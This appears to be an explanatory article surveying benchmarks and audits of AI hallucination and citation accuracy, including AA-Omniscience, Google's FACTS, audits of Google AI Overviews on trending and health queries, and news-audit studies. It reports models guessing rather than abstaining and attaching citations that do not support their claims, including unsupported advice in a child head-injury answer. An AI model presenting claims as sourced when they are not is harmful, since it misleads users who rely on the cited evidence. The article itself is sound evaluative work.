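Model A has a far higher hallucination rate than Model B, yet it gives fewer wrong answers. It answers most questions correctly but almost never abstains on the rest.

Real models show a similar pattern. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

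Fable gives more correct answers, but Carbon makes less than a quarter as many errors. Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. If only correct answers count, Fable scores about nine points higher. If each error subtracts three points, as in one of the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues tested, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2.

The most accurate model has had a high hallucination rate before. GPT-5.5 led on accuracy earlier in 2026, with 57%, but its net score on the earlier version of Artificial Analysis's benchmark was 20, which implies a hallucination rate of about 86%. The lowest rate was 28% when the benchmark launched, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and is now 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Part of this decrease may come from version 1.1 removing questions that had become too easy. A model can also get a low rate by declining almost every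 question, but its net score would then be near zero.

Models show little sign of having trained on the public questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

Fan and colleagues asked models without search 350 short questions to see which ones led to guesses. Some questions were about invented artworks and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones. The models tended to decline when the item was invented and to guess when it was real. This fits the research on Claude's internals, in which a partly familiar name suppressed the model's default reply that it doesn't know.

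AA-Omniscience doesn't test whether a model that sensibly declines to answer without tools also searches at the right times when it has them. Zeng and colleagues' results with a calculation tool suggest that such a model may not.

### Separate scores for memory and search

Google's FACTS suite scores memory and search in separate tests. These are the accuracy figures for three models of late 2025, in percent, as reported in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*:

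| Model | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

The models are 46 points apart on memory and 11 on search. A model that remembers far less can therefore come close to the others when it can look things up, which mildly supports Karpathy's idea of a small core that relies on tools. But the two tests use different questions, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't measure the gain from search.

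Claude's memory score may also understate what it knows. Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates when AA-Omniscience launched, so they were more likely than others to decline to answer, and a plain accuracy score gives no credit for declining.

The ranking depends on what the tester scores. GPT-5 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 on the search test in FACTS, but Claude did better than the newer GPT-5.2 in a test where Fan and colleagues also checked the citations. Hacks/Hackers notes that Google designed FACTS and that Google's model came first, although the suite draws on outside sources and keeps some questions private.

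### Google's AI Overviews

Benchmarks test a model through a developer's interface with instructions the researchers chose, while audits question the finished product as a user would. One of the most widely used products with web search is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. A version of Gemini writes them from web pages and attaches links. Google has described them as generally free of the hallucinations that affect other language models.

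Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split these into single claims and compared each with the full text of the pages that the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support, or about one in nine. The unsupported claims fall into three groups:

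| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the cited page describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page has 2023) |

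Only the claims in the second group directly contradict the overview's own evidence. The claim about festival tickets may well be true, and it could have come from a model's memory of earlier years. Errors were unevenly spread across overviews. All claims were supported in 42% of overviews, and fewer than half were supported in 3%.

Some of the 11% comes from the method. The researchers did not download pages from social media and video sites, and more than half of the unsupported claims appeared in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every one of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Xu and colleagues call this a floor, but the true rate could be even lower because overviews about the weather use live data. By the time the researchers fetched the cited page, often hours or days later, the temperature on it had changed.

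How credible a cited site was had little to do with whether it supported the claim. This matches the results for research papers, where a model could pick an excellent source and still misreport it.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found far worse support on health questions. In September 2026, the researchers submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic medical conversations. An automated classifier found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than human readers, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated 56.7%, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

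The two audits measured different things, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues found 94.8% of health claims supported, but they had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench questions, which averaged 44 words and often included a patient's particular circumstances. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page that an overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages cited for that statement. If an overview cited a page that supported a correct claim but attached the link to a different statement, the claim would pass the first audit and fail the second.

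### Grounding and accuracy

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews using scoring guides that physicians had written for each question. Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness, losing points mostly for what they left out. Where physicians had warned against a specific inaccurate or harmful claim in the guide, 22% of overviews made one.

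Overviews with well-supported statements scored no better than those with poorly supported ones (correlation 0.01), and overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. If Gemini had taken its answers from the cited pages, better-supported overviews should have scored higher, at least when the pages were sound.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the pages might be out of date, that Gemini might rely mainly on its weights, or that it might write the answer first and then attach links that seem to fit. They acknowledge that the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

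In one overview, Gemini answered a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. It advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Gemini may have remembered this advice, which is common, read it on a page that it retrieved but didn't cite, or misread a page that recommended watching the child for symptoms. The user can't tell which of these happened, because the overview would look the same in each case.

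Asking Gemini the same question without retrieval would help show whether the advice came from memory. If it gave the same advice, memory would be a more likely source, although a retrieved page could still have contributed. A full answer would also require checking the pages as Gemini received them. Google could do this from its own records, but outside auditors see only the finished overview and its links.

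### Audits by journalists and fact-checkers

The same difficulty affects audits of chatbots. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Full Fact's staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

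Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old rules or figures as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

That second error looks like misapplied knowledge, but it could equally come from a search that returned a government page for England, or from a page whose opening paragraph didn't mention that the rules differ in Scotland. Repeating the questions daily shows when an answer changes but not why, because the cause could be different search results, a software update or ordinary randomness in the model's output.

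In August 2026, Full Fact also reported that chatbots gave false information about topics such as AI-generated images both before and after it published fact-checks on them. The later errors are more informative because a correction was on the web by then, so the chatbot either failed to find it or failed to use it.

A larger audit by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries classified problems by how they appear to a reader. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 responses, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Sourcing problems affected 31% of responses and factual inaccuracies 20%. These categories help an editor decide whether to trust a summary, but they don't show the cause of an error, since a missing source or a wrong date can come from either the model's memory or a misread article.

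*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. So access to false pages doesn't always produce false answers. The chatbots may have debunked a story from memory or from a fact-check they found.

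### An audit that traced the errors

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test that reduced uncertainty about the causes of errors by asking only about that day's news. Six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from BBC stories in six regional services over two weeks in February 2026. They answered each question on the day its story was published, when their weights could seldom contain the answer.

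The best chatbots answered correctly about 95% of the time. The researchers had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had not found relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a different source on the same subject and answered from that. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer.

Fan and colleagues found the opposite weakness in models, which located real papers but misreported them. Much of this difference comes from the tasks, since picking one detail from a short news story, with five options, is easier than writing a detailed account of a research paper. When the Stanford team let chatbots answer in their own words for a day, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17%.

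The chatbots did worst on questions from the BBC's Hindi service, with an average of 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. They often answered the Hindi questions from English-language pages. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi story said 7%, but a chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10% to 12% and answered 10%. The audit counts that as an error because it doesn't match the BBC, although the site's figure may have been a fair estimate.

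Some failures to find the right article had legal causes. The BBC restricts automated access to its site, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its responses. A model whose developer respects such restrictions will do worse on this test, even with a good search engine.

The researchers also planted a false detail in some of the American and Canadian questions. The four leading chatbots in this test had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so it sometimes noticed a false detail and still answered wrongly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) treats these results as suggestive because they cover only 100 questions per model over four days.

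Even this audit can't completely rule out answers from memory. A chatbot that found nothing relevant still had to choose one of five options, and may have chosen an older figure it remembered. The researchers would have classified that answer as a retrieval failure, because the search failed first.
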